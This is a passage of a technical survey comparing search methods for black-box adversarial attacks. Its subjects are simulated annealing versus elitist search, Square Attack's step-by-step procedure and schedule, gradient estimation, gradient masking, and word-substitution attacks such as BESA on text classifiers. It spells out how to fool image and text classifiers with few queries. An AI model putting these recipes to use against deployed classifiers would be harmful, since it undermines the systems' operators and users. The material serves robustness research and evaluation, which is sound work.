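In their second, more realistic test, they trained a small neural network to recognise buried nylon and wood objects in microwave sensor readings, changing all its weights slightly at each step. The table gives the lowest error found during a run, averaged over 50 runs.

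| Temperature, changing linearly | Lowest error in 4,096 steps | Lowest error in 16,384 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout (elitist search) | 0.379 | 0.355 |
| Cooling from 0.0125 to 0 | 0.253 | 0.190 |
| Cooling from 0.009 to 0.0045 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
| Constant at 0.009 | 0.275 | 0.198 |
| Warming from 0.007 to 0.0105 | 0.262 | 0.194 |
| Cooling from 0.5 to 0 | 0.515 | 0.500 |

Accepting worse candidates roughly halved the error in the longer runs, compared with the elitist search, which never accepts them, and cut it by up to a third in the shorter ones. Whether the temperature rose or fell made little difference. Each average is uncertain by about 0.01, so we can't rank the four schedules in the middle of the table from the longer runs. The range of temperatures mattered much more, and starting at 0.5 was worse than the elitist search. Boese and Kahng did not give the elitist search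 restarts or larger moves, which might have narrowed the gap.

### Threshold accepting and late acceptance

Threshold accepting, which Dueck and Scheuer proposed in 1990, replaces the Metropolis rule with a cut-off. The search accepts a worse candidate if the difference in score is no larger than a threshold, which usually falls during the run. With a threshold of zero, the method is an ordinary local search, as Schumann notes in *TAopt*, the documentation for an R implementation.

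Simulated annealing is threshold accepting with random thresholds. The Metropolis test accepts a move if a random number u is below exp(−δ/T), which is the same as requiring δ to be below −T·ln u. Each step therefore draws a new threshold, and these thresholds average T. At T = 0.02, for example, the threshold is above 0.05 in 8.2% of steps. *On the Convergence of "Threshold Accepting"* (Althöfer and Koschnick, 1991) used this relationship to prove that suitable threshold sequences exist, but did not show how to construct them. According to *Improving Simulated Annealing through Derandomization* (2015), their proof was still the only convergence result for threshold accepting.

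When the number of steps is fixed, the average result of simulated annealing is an average over all the threshold sequences that the random numbers could produce. For any annealing schedule, at least one fixed sequence of thresholds must therefore do at least as well as this average on the same landscape. Franz, Hoffmann and Salamon proved in 2001 that threshold accepting is optimal in this sense among a broad class of acceptance rules.

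The comparison holds only for a fixed landscape, proposal and number of steps. The competing rule must use only the size of the loss, accept large losses no more often than small ones, and follow a schedule fixed in advance. Performance must be measured as an average over runs, such as the expected best score or the chance of visiting the optimum.

The result doesn't specify which thresholds to use. Working them out requires detailed knowledge of the landscape, and the best sequence may have to rise as well as fall. *Estimation of Calculation Time Needed*, a book chapter on optimisation, mentions a finite sequence that lets threshold accepting reach the optimum on one special class of problems, and that sequence does not fall steadily. A simple falling sequence can still do worse than annealing. On CLIFF, for instance, any threshold high enough to allow the three-point drop also allows every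 one-point loss.

Late acceptance, a method by Burke and Bykov, needs no temperatures or thresholds. The search accepts a new candidate if it is at least as good as the current one or the one that was current L steps earlier. L is the only setting. Because the rule only compares scores, changing their units has no effect on it.

Suppose L is 50 and the search is at the sentence that lowers the classifier's confidence by 0.30. It accepts the neighbour at 0.25 only if the sentence it held 50 steps earlier scored 0.25 or lower. Once it has spent 50 steps at 0.30, it becomes an elitist search, accepting no further losses, and can remain stuck for the rest of the budget. A larger L gives it longer to find a way out but slows its progress. With L = 1,000 and a budget of 1,000 queries, the search accepts anything at least as good as its starting point.

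### Schedules under limits of 50 to 500 milliseconds

Çalıkyılmaz and colleagues tested four cooling schedules under strict time limits: constant, geometric, logarithmic and inverse-time. On randomly generated problems, the best versions of simulated annealing nearly always used inverse-time or geometric cooling. A constant temperature was best only for a small range of time limits on one class of problems, and logarithmic cooling was never best. Results on standard benchmarks were similar. The main exception was splitting a 512-point network in two, where logarithmic cooling was best over much of the range of time limits.

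Inverse-time cooling involves very little annealing. Even from the study's highest starting temperature, 4, the temperature falls to 0.04 after 99 steps. At that temperature the Metropolis rule accepts a one-point loss about once in 72 billion trials. In the network problems where every link counts the same, the smallest possible loss is one point, so the search was effectively elitist after the first hundred steps. An elitist search that accepts ties might therefore have done just as well, but the study did not include one.

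The best versions also usually varied the number of changes they made at each step. Under two of the rules for setting that number, a lower temperature also led to smaller changes. In those versions, a schedule may have succeeded as much because it shrank the moves as because of the losses it allowed.

### Setting the temperature from pilot queries

The neural network results suggest that a searcher should first find the right range of temperatures. A few pilot queries can give an estimate. The searcher queries the starting candidate and, say, 39 random neighbours, and notes how much worse each one is. If the average loss is m and the search should at first accept a share s of its losses, a common formula is

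T₀ = m / ln(1/s).

With m = 0.02 and s = 20%, the starting temperature is 0.0124. A target of 0.1% at the end gives a temperature of 0.0029. Geometric cooling between the two over the remaining 960 queries multiplies the temperature by about 0.9985 per query.

The formula is rough because it treats every loss as if it were the average size. Smaller losses are much more likely to be accepted, so the search accepts more than intended. If losses follow an exponential distribution, with many small and few large, it accepts 38% of losses instead of 20%. The searcher can correct this without further queries by averaging exp(−δ/T) over the recorded losses and adjusting T until the average is 20%. For the exponential distribution, this lowers the starting temperature to 0.005.

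For threshold accepting, the searcher can sort the recorded losses, use the median as the first threshold, and then move down the list. The R function *TAopt* in NMOF also takes a set number of initial steps before the main search.

Forty pilot queries use 4% of a budget of 1,000, but 20% of a budget of 200. Using only ten would leave the average loss uncertain by about a third, compared with a sixth for forty (again assuming an exponential distribution). Neighbours that are better than the starting candidate provide no losses to measure, but the search can start from the best of them.

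A greater problem is that losses near the starting point may not be typical. Changing one word may barely shift a classifier's confidence when it is 99.9%, but the same change could shift it much more once it has fallen to 60%. A temperature based on the first measurements would then be too low when the search reaches a local optimum. To avoid this, the searcher can begin with an elitist search and record the losses it rejects, which requires no extra queries and samples the region where the search gets stuck. The searcher can then use these losses to set the temperature and continue with annealing if enough of the budget remains.

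Another option is to tune the schedule in advance on similar problems and reuse the settings, as the optimisation research group SECQUOIA describes in a benchmarking tutorial. Tuning can take many queries. Boese and Kahng's main comparison used 50 runs of each of 30 schedules, about 24.6 million steps in total, to find a good schedule for runs of 16,384 steps. The same comparison for a 1,000-query search would take 1.5 million queries, or 150 extra queries per search if the settings were reused for 10,000 searches.

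## Image classifiers: random search against estimated gradients

An attacker who wants a classifier to mislabel a slightly altered image can use the classifier's scores in two main ways. The attacker can estimate the gradient, the direction in which the objective improves fastest, and step along it, or try random changes and keep those that help. Square Attack, a standard random-search attack, makes smaller changes as it runs, on a schedule fixed in advance. Simulated annealing also follows a fixed schedule, but uses it to accept worse candidates less often over time, whereas Square Attack never accepts them. In the tests reported in the paper that introduced it, Square Attack needed fewer queries than the methods that estimate gradients.

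### Estimating a gradient from queries

The simplest way to estimate the gradient is with finite differences. The attacker queries the model with the image, raises one pixel value by a small amount h, queries again and divides the change in the objective by h. This approximates the slope for that value. Repeating the process for every pixel value gives an estimate of the whole gradient.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, three per pixel. Estimating the gradient by changing one number at a time therefore takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unchanged image, which is 15 times the common budget of 10,000. An attacker who used the whole budget this way would estimate less than 7% of the gradient's components and have no queries left to take a step.

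Finite differences also depend on the smoothness assumption. The slope over a small h has to predict the effect of a larger step, and the effects of changing each input value separately have to add up to the effect of changing them all together. Making h very small doesn't solve the problem, because the score may then change too little to show up in the classifier's output.

Random directions reduce the cost by changing every number at once. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, describe how natural evolution strategies (NES) do this. The attacker draws N random directions ξ₁ to ξ_N, each with one normally distributed number for every number in the image x, and computes

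gradient ≈ (1/(σN)) · Σ f(x + σξₙ)·ξₙ,

where f is the objective and σ sets the size of the changes. Directions with high scores get more weight. If f is smooth and σ is small, the average over many draws is close to the gradient. Strictly speaking, NES climbs the average of f over a small region around the image. This evens out small kinks, but the average helps only if the objective has a consistent slope across the region.

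With few directions, the estimate is very noisy. If the objective is exactly linear and the attacker subtracts the unchanged image's score from each result, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(N/(N + d)), where N is the number of directions and d is the number of dimensions. For the 224 × 224 image and 100 directions, this is 0.026, so a step along the estimate gains 2.6% as much as an equally long step along the true gradient. Raising the cosine to 0.5 takes about 50,000 directions.

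The attacker could instead use the same 100 directions as moves and keep each one that improves the objective. Even on a linear objective, where the smoothness assumption holds exactly, this random search gains about 56% as much as the gradient estimate for a perturbation of the same length.

Both approaches work better in fewer dimensions. If the attacker perturbs an 18 × 18 grid of coarse tiles, with three numbers per tile, d falls to 972, and a gradient estimate from 100 directions has a cosine of 0.31 with the part of the gradient that the tiles can represent. Tiling works because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Bandits-TD, one of the gradient-based methods in the earlier comparison at 200 queries, also uses this similarity.

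### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) minimises the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier mislabels the image when this loss falls below zero. In the main tests, the attack may change each pixel value by at most ε = 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Successful perturbations usually change almost every number by the full amount allowed. The attack therefore sets each number to ε above or ε below its original value, except where this would take it outside the range from 0 to 1. It works as follows:

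1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, choosing +ε or −ε at random for each colour channel of each stripe.
2. Place a square of the current size at a random position.
3. For each of the three colour channels, choose +ε or −ε and apply it to the whole square.
4. Query the new image. Keep the change only if the loss is lower than the best so far.
5. Stop when the label changes or the budget runs out.

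The initial square covers 5% of the image, and its area halves at eight fixed points in the search. The sizes below are for a 224 × 224 image and 10,000 queries.

| Queries used | Share of the image | Side of the square in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 5% | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 2.5% | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 1.25% | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 0.63% | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.31% | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 0.16% | 9 |
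| 4,000 to 6,000 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 0.04% | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 0.02% | 3 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues stretch or compress the schedule to fit other query budgets. They compare it to the shrinking step size in gradient-based optimisation. Like a cooling schedule, it moves from large changes to small ones, but it does not affect which changes are accepted. Under the Metropolis rule, this corresponds to a temperature of zero throughout. The attack is even stricter than the elitist searches on CLIFF, because it also rejects ties.

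The number of possible moves may explain why this strictness does little harm. The ten-word sentence had only fifty neighbours, so a search could easily get stuck at a local optimum. In an image, a square of side 25 can take 200 × 200 positions and eight combinations of signs, which gives 320,000 possible moves. A search with 10,000 queries can try only a small fraction of these, so it is more likely to use up its queries than to reach a local optimum.

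Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with a budget of 10,000 queries per photograph. The table compares the attack with three earlier methods on three standard networks. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, and Bandits is the method on which Bandits-TD is based.

| Method | Failures, Inception v3 | Average queries, Inception v3 | Average queries, ResNet-50 | Average queries, VGG-16 |
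|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% | 197 | 73 | 31 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% | 471 | 129 | 95 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% | 722 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandits | 3.4% | 957 | 727 | 394 |

On the other two networks, Square Attack's failure rate rounded to 0.0%. SignHunter had the next-lowest average query count, at 1.8 to 3 times Square Attack's. These averages cover only successful attacks. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the Inception v3 averages to 226 for Square Attack and 566 for SignHunter, which slightly widens Square Attack's lead.

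Square Attack's median on VGG-16 was a single query, so the initial stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images. A best-of-N attack that drew new stripes for each query would have matched that median without any local search, but the comparison did not include one.

### Why the shape of the moves matters

Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested versions of the attack on ResNet-50, changing one part at a time. Every version eventually succeeded on all the images, but the number of queries needed varied widely.

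| Pixels changed in each move | Signs within a move | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | One per number | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per number | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
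| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

All six versions use the same elitist rule, but the best needs less than a fifth as many queries as the worst. With scattered pixels and independent signs, Square Attack would have needed more queries than SignHunter, which averaged 129.

Squares suit these networks because the first layer processes small patches of the image. If a filter covers 3 × 3 pixels and the attacker changes 36 pixels, a 6 × 6 square completely fills the filter at 16 positions. A 3 × 12 rectangle fills it at only 10, and scattered pixels rarely fill it at all.

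Using one sign per colour channel helps because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. If every gradient in a 25 × 25 block has the same sign and size, a uniform change has 625 times the effect of changing one pixel. With independent random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the average size of the total is about 20 times the effect of one pixel.

Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the smallest expected gradient during this kind of random search shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, if the objective is smooth and the step size suits T. The search therefore gets close to a point where the objective is locally flat, but that point may not be an adversarial image. The proof also does not account for the limit on the perturbation.

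The guarantee doesn't cover the uniform squares, which worked best. It requires random moves to make some progress in every possible direction, and uniform squares can't do this. For example, if the loss fell only along a checkerboard pattern of alternating signs, the effects within a uniform 2 × 2 square would cancel out. Choosing the signs within each square independently restores the guarantee but raises the average from 73 queries to 153. On real images, assuming that neighbouring pixels matter in similar ways was more useful than having the guarantee.

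### Gradient masking

A classifier that is easy to fool can still resist gradient-based attacks if its gradients vanish or point in unhelpful directions, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth. Most tiny changes have no effect on its output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Finite differences with a small step size h fail for the same reason. But a change of 0.3, a common limit for images of handwritten digits, crosses three rounding thresholds and can easily change the label.

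Square Attack can get past such masking because it compares the scores of images that differ by large amounts. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network was trained to resist perturbations with a limit on each pixel, but the test instead limited the perturbation's overall length to 2.5. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, repeatedly takes a gradient step and then moves the image back within the limit. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of images the network still classified correctly under attack. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per image.

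| Attack | What it uses | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | Estimated gradient signs | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Random changes to single pixels | 75.8% |
| PGD, one run | Exact gradients | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | Exact gradients | 36.0% |
| Bandits | Estimated gradients | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Random square-shaped changes | 2.4% |

Someone who evaluated the network with PGD alone would have concluded that it withstood attacks on more than a third of the images, but Square Attack fooled it on almost all of those images. Avoiding gradients was not enough by itself, since SimBA also avoids them and did worse than a single run of PGD. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, SignHunter did poorly because it searches only perturbations that change every pixel equally, which are a bad fit for a limit on overall length.

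Restarts sometimes overcome masking too. On MNIST, a single run of PGD against two defences, Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing, left robust accuracies of 62.4% and 70.6%. With 10,000 restarts, these fell to 4.1% and 5.0%. Square Attack reached 6.1% and 2.6% in a single run of 20,000 queries.

The robust accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might fool the classifier on more images. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the MNIST network from the table under the kind of limit it was trained for, a change of at most 0.3 per pixel. Square Attack left a robust accuracy of 88.25%, slightly above the 88.13% left by the best white-box attack. To get that close, it used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image.

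### When the classifier returns only a label

When a classifier returns only its predicted label, every image the search tries scores the same until one succeeds, as in the ten-word example. Until then, Square Attack would reject every change as a tie and keep testing single squares on top of its original stripes.

One solution, used by the OPT attack, is to minimize a different objective, the distance an image has to move in a given direction before its label changes. This distance usually varies gradually with the direction, so the search can improve the direction step by step. However, each measurement takes several queries, because the attack has to narrow down where the label changes.

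Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, kept the flat objective and applied Bayesian optimisation, the method behind their earlier Bayes-Attack. With ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 67.5% of ImageNet images against ResNet-50, compared with 5.7% for OPT and 10.3% for its refinement Sign-OPT. Successful Bayesian attacks took 46 queries on average.

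This success is little evidence about whether learning from scores helps. The attack stops at its first success, so until then every score in its statistical model is the same. The model can't be used to identify promising regions, only to direct the search away from images already tried. In effect, the method is best-of-N with draws spread evenly over a space of coarse perturbations. The main comparison did not include ordinary random draws from the same space, so it is unclear how much the even spacing helped.

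The choice of space affected the success rate. With a limit of 20 on the perturbation's overall length, the Bayesian attack succeeded on 66.7% of images when it combined low-frequency wave patterns and 33.3% when it combined random noise patterns. Giving Sign-OPT the wave patterns raised its success rate from 43.5% to 56.0%.

### Evidence that the score is smooth

SimBA, the attack that did poorly against the masked network, provides some of the most direct evidence for smoothness on ordinary classifiers. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) start with a set of directions at right angles to one another. At each step they choose one at random and add a small multiple of it to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, they keep the change. Otherwise they try subtracting the same multiple, and if that doesn't help either, they discard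 the direction. SimBA is therefore another elitist search, and it uses 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update.

"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" reports that, on ResNet-50, the probability of the correct class fell on average almost in proportion to the step size. Either adding or subtracting the change lowered the probability for 98% of low-frequency wave patterns, but for only 73% of single pixels. For the other 27% of pixels, either the curvature outweighed the slope or the pixel had no useful effect. The smoothness assumption therefore describes broad, coarse changes better than changes to individual pixels.

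SimBA needed a median of 944 queries when it searched over single pixels and 582 when it searched over coarse wave patterns. At the price Google then charged for its image-recognition service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 582 queries cost about 87 cents. When the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label, using wave patterns lowered the median from 7,038 queries to 4,854, but about 2.5% of the attacks still failed after 60,000 queries. All of them succeeded when the search used single pixels.

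Each new direction SimBA tries is at right angles to all the previous ones, so it cannot undo an earlier change, and its perturbation grows with every accepted step. At Guo and colleagues' step size of 0.2, the perturbation reaches a length of 5 after 625 accepted steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues used that length as the limit when they compared attacks on Inception v3. SimBA with wave patterns failed on 35.5% of images, and a version of Square Attack failed on 7.1%. On the images where SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

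Bayesian optimisation makes a more explicit smoothness assumption. The original Bayes-Attack by Shukla and colleagues models the score as a Gaussian process, a random function in which nearby inputs have similar values. If r is the distance between two perturbations in units that the method fits to the data, the assumed correlation between their scores is

(1 + √5·r + (5/3)·r²)·exp(−√5·r).

The formula gives 0.99 at r = 0.1, 0.52 at r = 1 and 0.03 at r = 3. A single query therefore also provides information about nearby inputs, if the real score varies as gradually as the formula assumes.

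The method becomes slow and unreliable in high dimensions, so Bayes-Attack searches a coarse grid and enlarges the result to cover the image. The largest grid for ImageNet had 972 numbers. On MNIST, most smaller grids worked better than the full 784 pixels, but a grid of nine numbers was too coarse. Shukla and colleagues chose the grid size on a separate set of images and did not include that tuning in their query counts.

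In the Bayes-Attack paper, the method outperformed its rivals below 200 queries, but Square Attack was not among them. Andriushchenko and colleagues later compared the two over the first 200 queries, and Square Attack did better on all three networks. The comparison was imperfect because the Bayes-Attack results came from its developers and covered a different sample of 500 images. It still shows that a model of the objective is not essential on a small budget if the random moves suit the network.

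### Annealing with 25 pixels

Few of these image attacks ever accept a worse candidate, but one in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha, 2022) does. Despite the title, it changed 25 pixels, each by any amount. A candidate has two coordinates and three colour values for each pixel, 125 numbers in total.

The original one-pixel attack used differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates and combines them to make new ones. Zhou and colleagues replaced it with generalised simulated annealing, which uses the Tsallis and Stariolo acceptance rule described earlier. They also chose the starting pixels from parts of the image that another attack had identified as important. They tested both methods against ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet images, with a limit of 15,000 queries per image.

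| Attack | Accuracy left | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | | |
| Differential evolution | 72% | 829 | 11,032 |
| Annealing, chosen starting pixels | 13% | 2,189 | 3,598 |

Annealing did far better overall, although differential evolution looks faster when only successful attacks are counted. The network misclassified 17 of the 100 images before any attack. Of the other 83, differential evolution fooled it on 11 and annealing on at least 70. A second table in the paper gives the network's accuracy after annealing as 11% instead of 13%, and only 11% is consistent with the reported query averages. Annealing still reduced accuracy to 13% with random starting pixels, so the choice of starting pixels explains little of its lead.

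The experiment doesn't show that accepting worse candidates caused the improvement. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a population-based search spreads too many queries over the whole image, even though the pixels that matter are often close together. Annealing works on one candidate at a time, but an elitist search does too, and they did not test one.

In generalised simulated annealing, the temperature controls the distribution of move sizes as well as the acceptance of losses, so moves tend to become smaller as the search cools. When the cooling formula's parameter q is 2, the schedule is close to the inverse-time schedule from the previous section, which cools so fast that a 15,000-query search may accept hardly any large losses for most of its run. The search's success could therefore come from the shrinking moves, as in Square Attack. Running the same moves on the same schedule, but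 rejecting every loss, would separate the two effects.

The software may be another factor. Zhou and colleagues refer readers to the documentation for dual annealing in SciPy, a scientific programming library. SciPy's routine also runs a conventional local search from promising candidates by default, and they do not say whether they turned off the local search.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Square Attack remains a common baseline. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) includes it among eleven attacks because it belongs to AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks for testing robustness. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that Square Attack has high success rates even though it relies on random sampling.

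Square Attack's success depends heavily on how the network was trained. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, updated 2026) tested it on 5,000 ImageNet images, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, less than a third of the 0.05 allowed in the original tests. The attack succeeded on 79% of images against an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 16% against a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training data.

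The strongest defences reduced its success further. The table lists success rates for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and for Swin-L, a much larger network whose training also used extensive data augmentation. TREMBA combines queries with surrogate models, networks the attacker controls and can study in full.

| Attack | Success against ResNet-50 | Success against Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 16.1% | 8.7% |
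| SignFlip (labels only) | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| TREMBA (queries and surrogates) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| AutoAttack (mainly white-box) | 43.8% | 26.0% |

Square Attack found far more failures than the other black-box attacks, but only about a third as many as AutoAttack. Gradients helped here, whereas on the masked MNIST network gradient-based attacks had missed the weakness. An evaluator with white-box access therefore needs both gradient-based attacks and random search.

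Attacks with better surrogates can also outperform random search. BASES, which combines several surrogate models and uses queries to adjust their weights, succeeded on 1.3% of images against Swin-L when its surrogates had ordinary training. After Djilani and colleagues added robust surrogates, its success rate rose to 12.6%, above Square Attack's 8.7%. That advantage comes from the attacker's prior knowledge of similar networks, and query counts don't include the work of obtaining that knowledge.

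Other recent work shows that the ranking of methods depends on the goal. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compared Square Attack with a method that optimises a smoothed version of the objective, using 100 selected images from each of three datasets. Square Attack succeeded on every image. The smoothing method matched it on MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) but succeeded less often on ImageNet. The smoothing method's perturbations were much smaller on all three datasets. Square Attack uses nearly all the perturbation it is allowed, so it is a poor choice for finding the smallest change that fools a classifier.

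Roith and colleagues tested consensus-based optimisation, in which a group of candidates drifts towards a weighted average of their positions while random noise keeps them exploring. To minimise an objective f, the method gives each candidate the weight exp(−αf). Worse candidates therefore still have some influence, and a smaller α gives them more, as a higher temperature would. The method did better than NES and similar methods on easier tasks, such as causing any wrong label on ImageNet. It did worst of all the methods tested when the attack had to produce a particular wrong label on ImageNet.

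## Text classifiers: replacing words under a budget

A text attack has to replace whole words, and a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so it cannot make changes as small as Square Attack's, which could shift thousands of pixel values slightly in one move. Choosing which words to replace, and with what, is a combinatorial problem like the ones for which Kirkpatrick and colleagues designed simulated annealing. One well-known text attack, BESA, uses annealing, and its paper reports almost perfect success. At the temperatures printed there, however, the Metropolis rule accepts nearly every move. In comparisons that gave each search method the same substitute words, simple methods did best on small budgets.

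### Choosing words and substitutes

The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) splits a text attack into four parts: a goal (such as any wrong label), the allowed transformations (such as swapping a word for a synonym), constraints (such as keeping the meaning) and a search method. The transformations and constraints determine the search space. If a text has W words with T substitutes each, the space contains (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. With five substitutes per word, that is about 60 million for a ten-word text and 3.7 quadrillion for a twenty-word text.

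Many attacks simplify the problem by first ranking the words by importance. To rank them, an attack deletes each word in turn, or replaces it with an unknown-word marker, and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Starting with the most important word, it then tries every substitute, keeps the best one and moves on to the next word until the label changes.

In each round, greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word and makes the best single replacement, with no separate ranking step. Beam search works the same way but keeps several sentences after each round, for example the best eight. Keeping lower-scoring sentences can help it recover from a bad early choice without a temperature.

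The table shows how many queries each method needs with five substitutes per word, if it changes each word at most once.

| Search | First change, 10 words | Whole search, 10 words | First change, 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | 15 | 60 | 155 |
| Greedy | 50 | 275 | 750 |
| Beam, width 8 | 50 | up to 1,850 | 750 |

### When a fixed order fails

Importance ranking measures each word's effect while all the others stay the same. Roth and colleagues point out that gradient-based scores make a similar assumption, and that the attacks usually succeed even though it probably fails in most cases. As an example of such a failure, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *BESA* that changing the three top-ranked words sometimes left the label intact, while changing only the first and third flipped it.

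For example, suppose a two-class classifier is 90% confident in the correct label, and its answer flips when that confidence falls below 50%.

| Words changed | Confidence in the correct label |
|---|---|
| First | 70% |
| First and second | 62% |
| First, second and third | 55% |
| First and third | 45% |

Importance ranking tests the first three rows in order and never reaches the fourth. The confidence falls at each step, so even a version that accepts only substitutions that lower the confidence would keep the second word's substitute. With ten words, there are 1,023 possible sets of words to change, and a fixed order tests at most ten of them.

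A search can solve this example without accepting a worse sentence. After changing the first word, greedy search would choose the third word next, because that gives a confidence of 45% rather than 62%. An elitist search that could restore original words would also succeed, because restoring the second word lowers the confidence from 55% to 45%. The example therefore supports reconsidering the order or allowing changes to be undone, rather than annealing.

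### BESA's temperatures

BESA hides each word in turn and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, to suggest replacements that fit the context. It discards replacements that differ too much in meaning or have a different part of speech. It then queries the classifier with each remaining replacement, keeps the most damaging one for each word, and ranks the words by that damage.

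The annealing stage chooses which of these substitutions to make. It minimises

y = (probability of the correct label) + 0.01 × (number of changed words).

An extra substitution is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. In the printed pseudo-code, the temperature starts at 1,000 and the search makes 20 trials at each temperature. Each trial picks a word at random from a range of ranks that moves down the list. The search divides the temperature by 2 after the first round, by 3 after the second and by 4 after the third. It stops when the temperature is 50 or lower, or as soon as the label changes.

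With these settings, a single move can raise the probability by at most 1 and the word count by one, so the largest possible loss per move is 1.01. Yang and colleagues don't derive this bound.

| Round | Temperature | Ranks of the words it can change | Chance of accepting a loss of 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 500 | 2 to 5 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 167 | 3 to 9 | 99.4% |

The next temperature would be 42, so the search ends after at most 60 trials. Even in the last round, the acceptance rule as printed would reject a more ordinary loss of 0.05 only about once in 3,300 trials, so it hardly selects among candidates. Accepting that loss about a fifth of the time would require a temperature near 0.03.

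The pseudo-code also has no step that restores an original word. Since BESA keeps practically every substitution, it changes the top-ranked word and then others from the top nine in a partly random order, stopping at the first success. Each run tests at most about nine different sentences, and the remaining trials repeat them.

This lets it find the combination of the first and third words, but only if the third word comes up before the second, fourth and fifth, which has a one-in-four chance. Testing every combination of the five top-ranked words would take 31 queries and would always include that pair.

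The annealing stage probably also uses only a small share of the queries. If ten substitutes per word pass the filters, choosing the best one for each word in an IMDB film review of average length (236 words) takes about 2,360 queries before the first annealing trial.

### BESA's results

Yang and colleagues attacked six kinds of classifier on five datasets, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table gives their results against a BERT classifier on IMDB and on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews. PWWS is a form of importance ranking that also factors in how much damage each word's best substitute does.

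| Attack | Source of substitutes | IMDB success | IMDB words changed | MR success | MR words changed | IMDB run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Word embeddings | 93.87% | 10.12% | 73.90% | 20.91% | 4.9 hours |
| PWWS | WordNet | 97.15% | 5.21% | 81.02% | 14.67% | 7.4 hours |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | not completed | not completed | 92.41% | 11.93% | not completed |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 84.67% | 7.84% | 63.23% | 15.32% | 5.3 hours |
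| BAE | BERT | 89.92% | 4.76% | 83.16% | 14.44% | 2.1 hours |
| BESA | BERT | 99.78% | 2.70% | 97.86% | 11.02% | 15.6 hours |

BESA succeeded most often and changed the fewest words, but it took three to nine times as long as TextFooler across the five datasets. Yang and colleagues report run times but not query counts, so it is unclear how BESA would do on a fixed query budget.

They credit annealing for the improvement, but three of their five baselines drew substitutes from other sources. TextFooler used nearby words in an embedding space, where words with similar uses lie close together, while PWWS and the particle swarm used the WordNet and HowNet dictionaries. BAE and BERT-Attack make a better comparison because they also used BERT. However, they ranked words by deleting or hiding them, whereas BESA ranked them by the effect of their best substitutes. The comparison did not include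 BESA with the same substitutes and ranking but no annealing. (The code behind the results may also differ from the printed version.)

### The same substitutes for every search

In *Searching for a Search Method* (2020), Yoo, Morris and colleagues responded to this kind of comparison. They argued that new attacks often change the search method and the search space together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Their benchmark therefore gave every method the same substitutes and constraints.

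They repeated it with substitutes from word embeddings, HowNet and WordNet. They attacked a BERT classifier and an LSTM, an older type of network, on Yelp reviews, MR and SNLI. In SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. The objective was one minus the probability of the correct label, and no search could change the same word twice.

The search space strongly affected the success rate. Greedy search fooled BERT on 20.6% of MR sentences with the embedding substitutes, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. Within each space, the best method beat greedy search by only 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Differences between the search spaces in the BESA experiments could therefore easily hide the effect of annealing.

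The table shows the WordNet results against BERT. The query averages count only successful attacks.

| Search | MR success | MR queries | Yelp success | Yelp queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, best substitute | 53.4% | 24 | 53.9% | 118 |
| Importance ranking, unknown-word marker | 55.6% | 40 | 55.3% | 232 |
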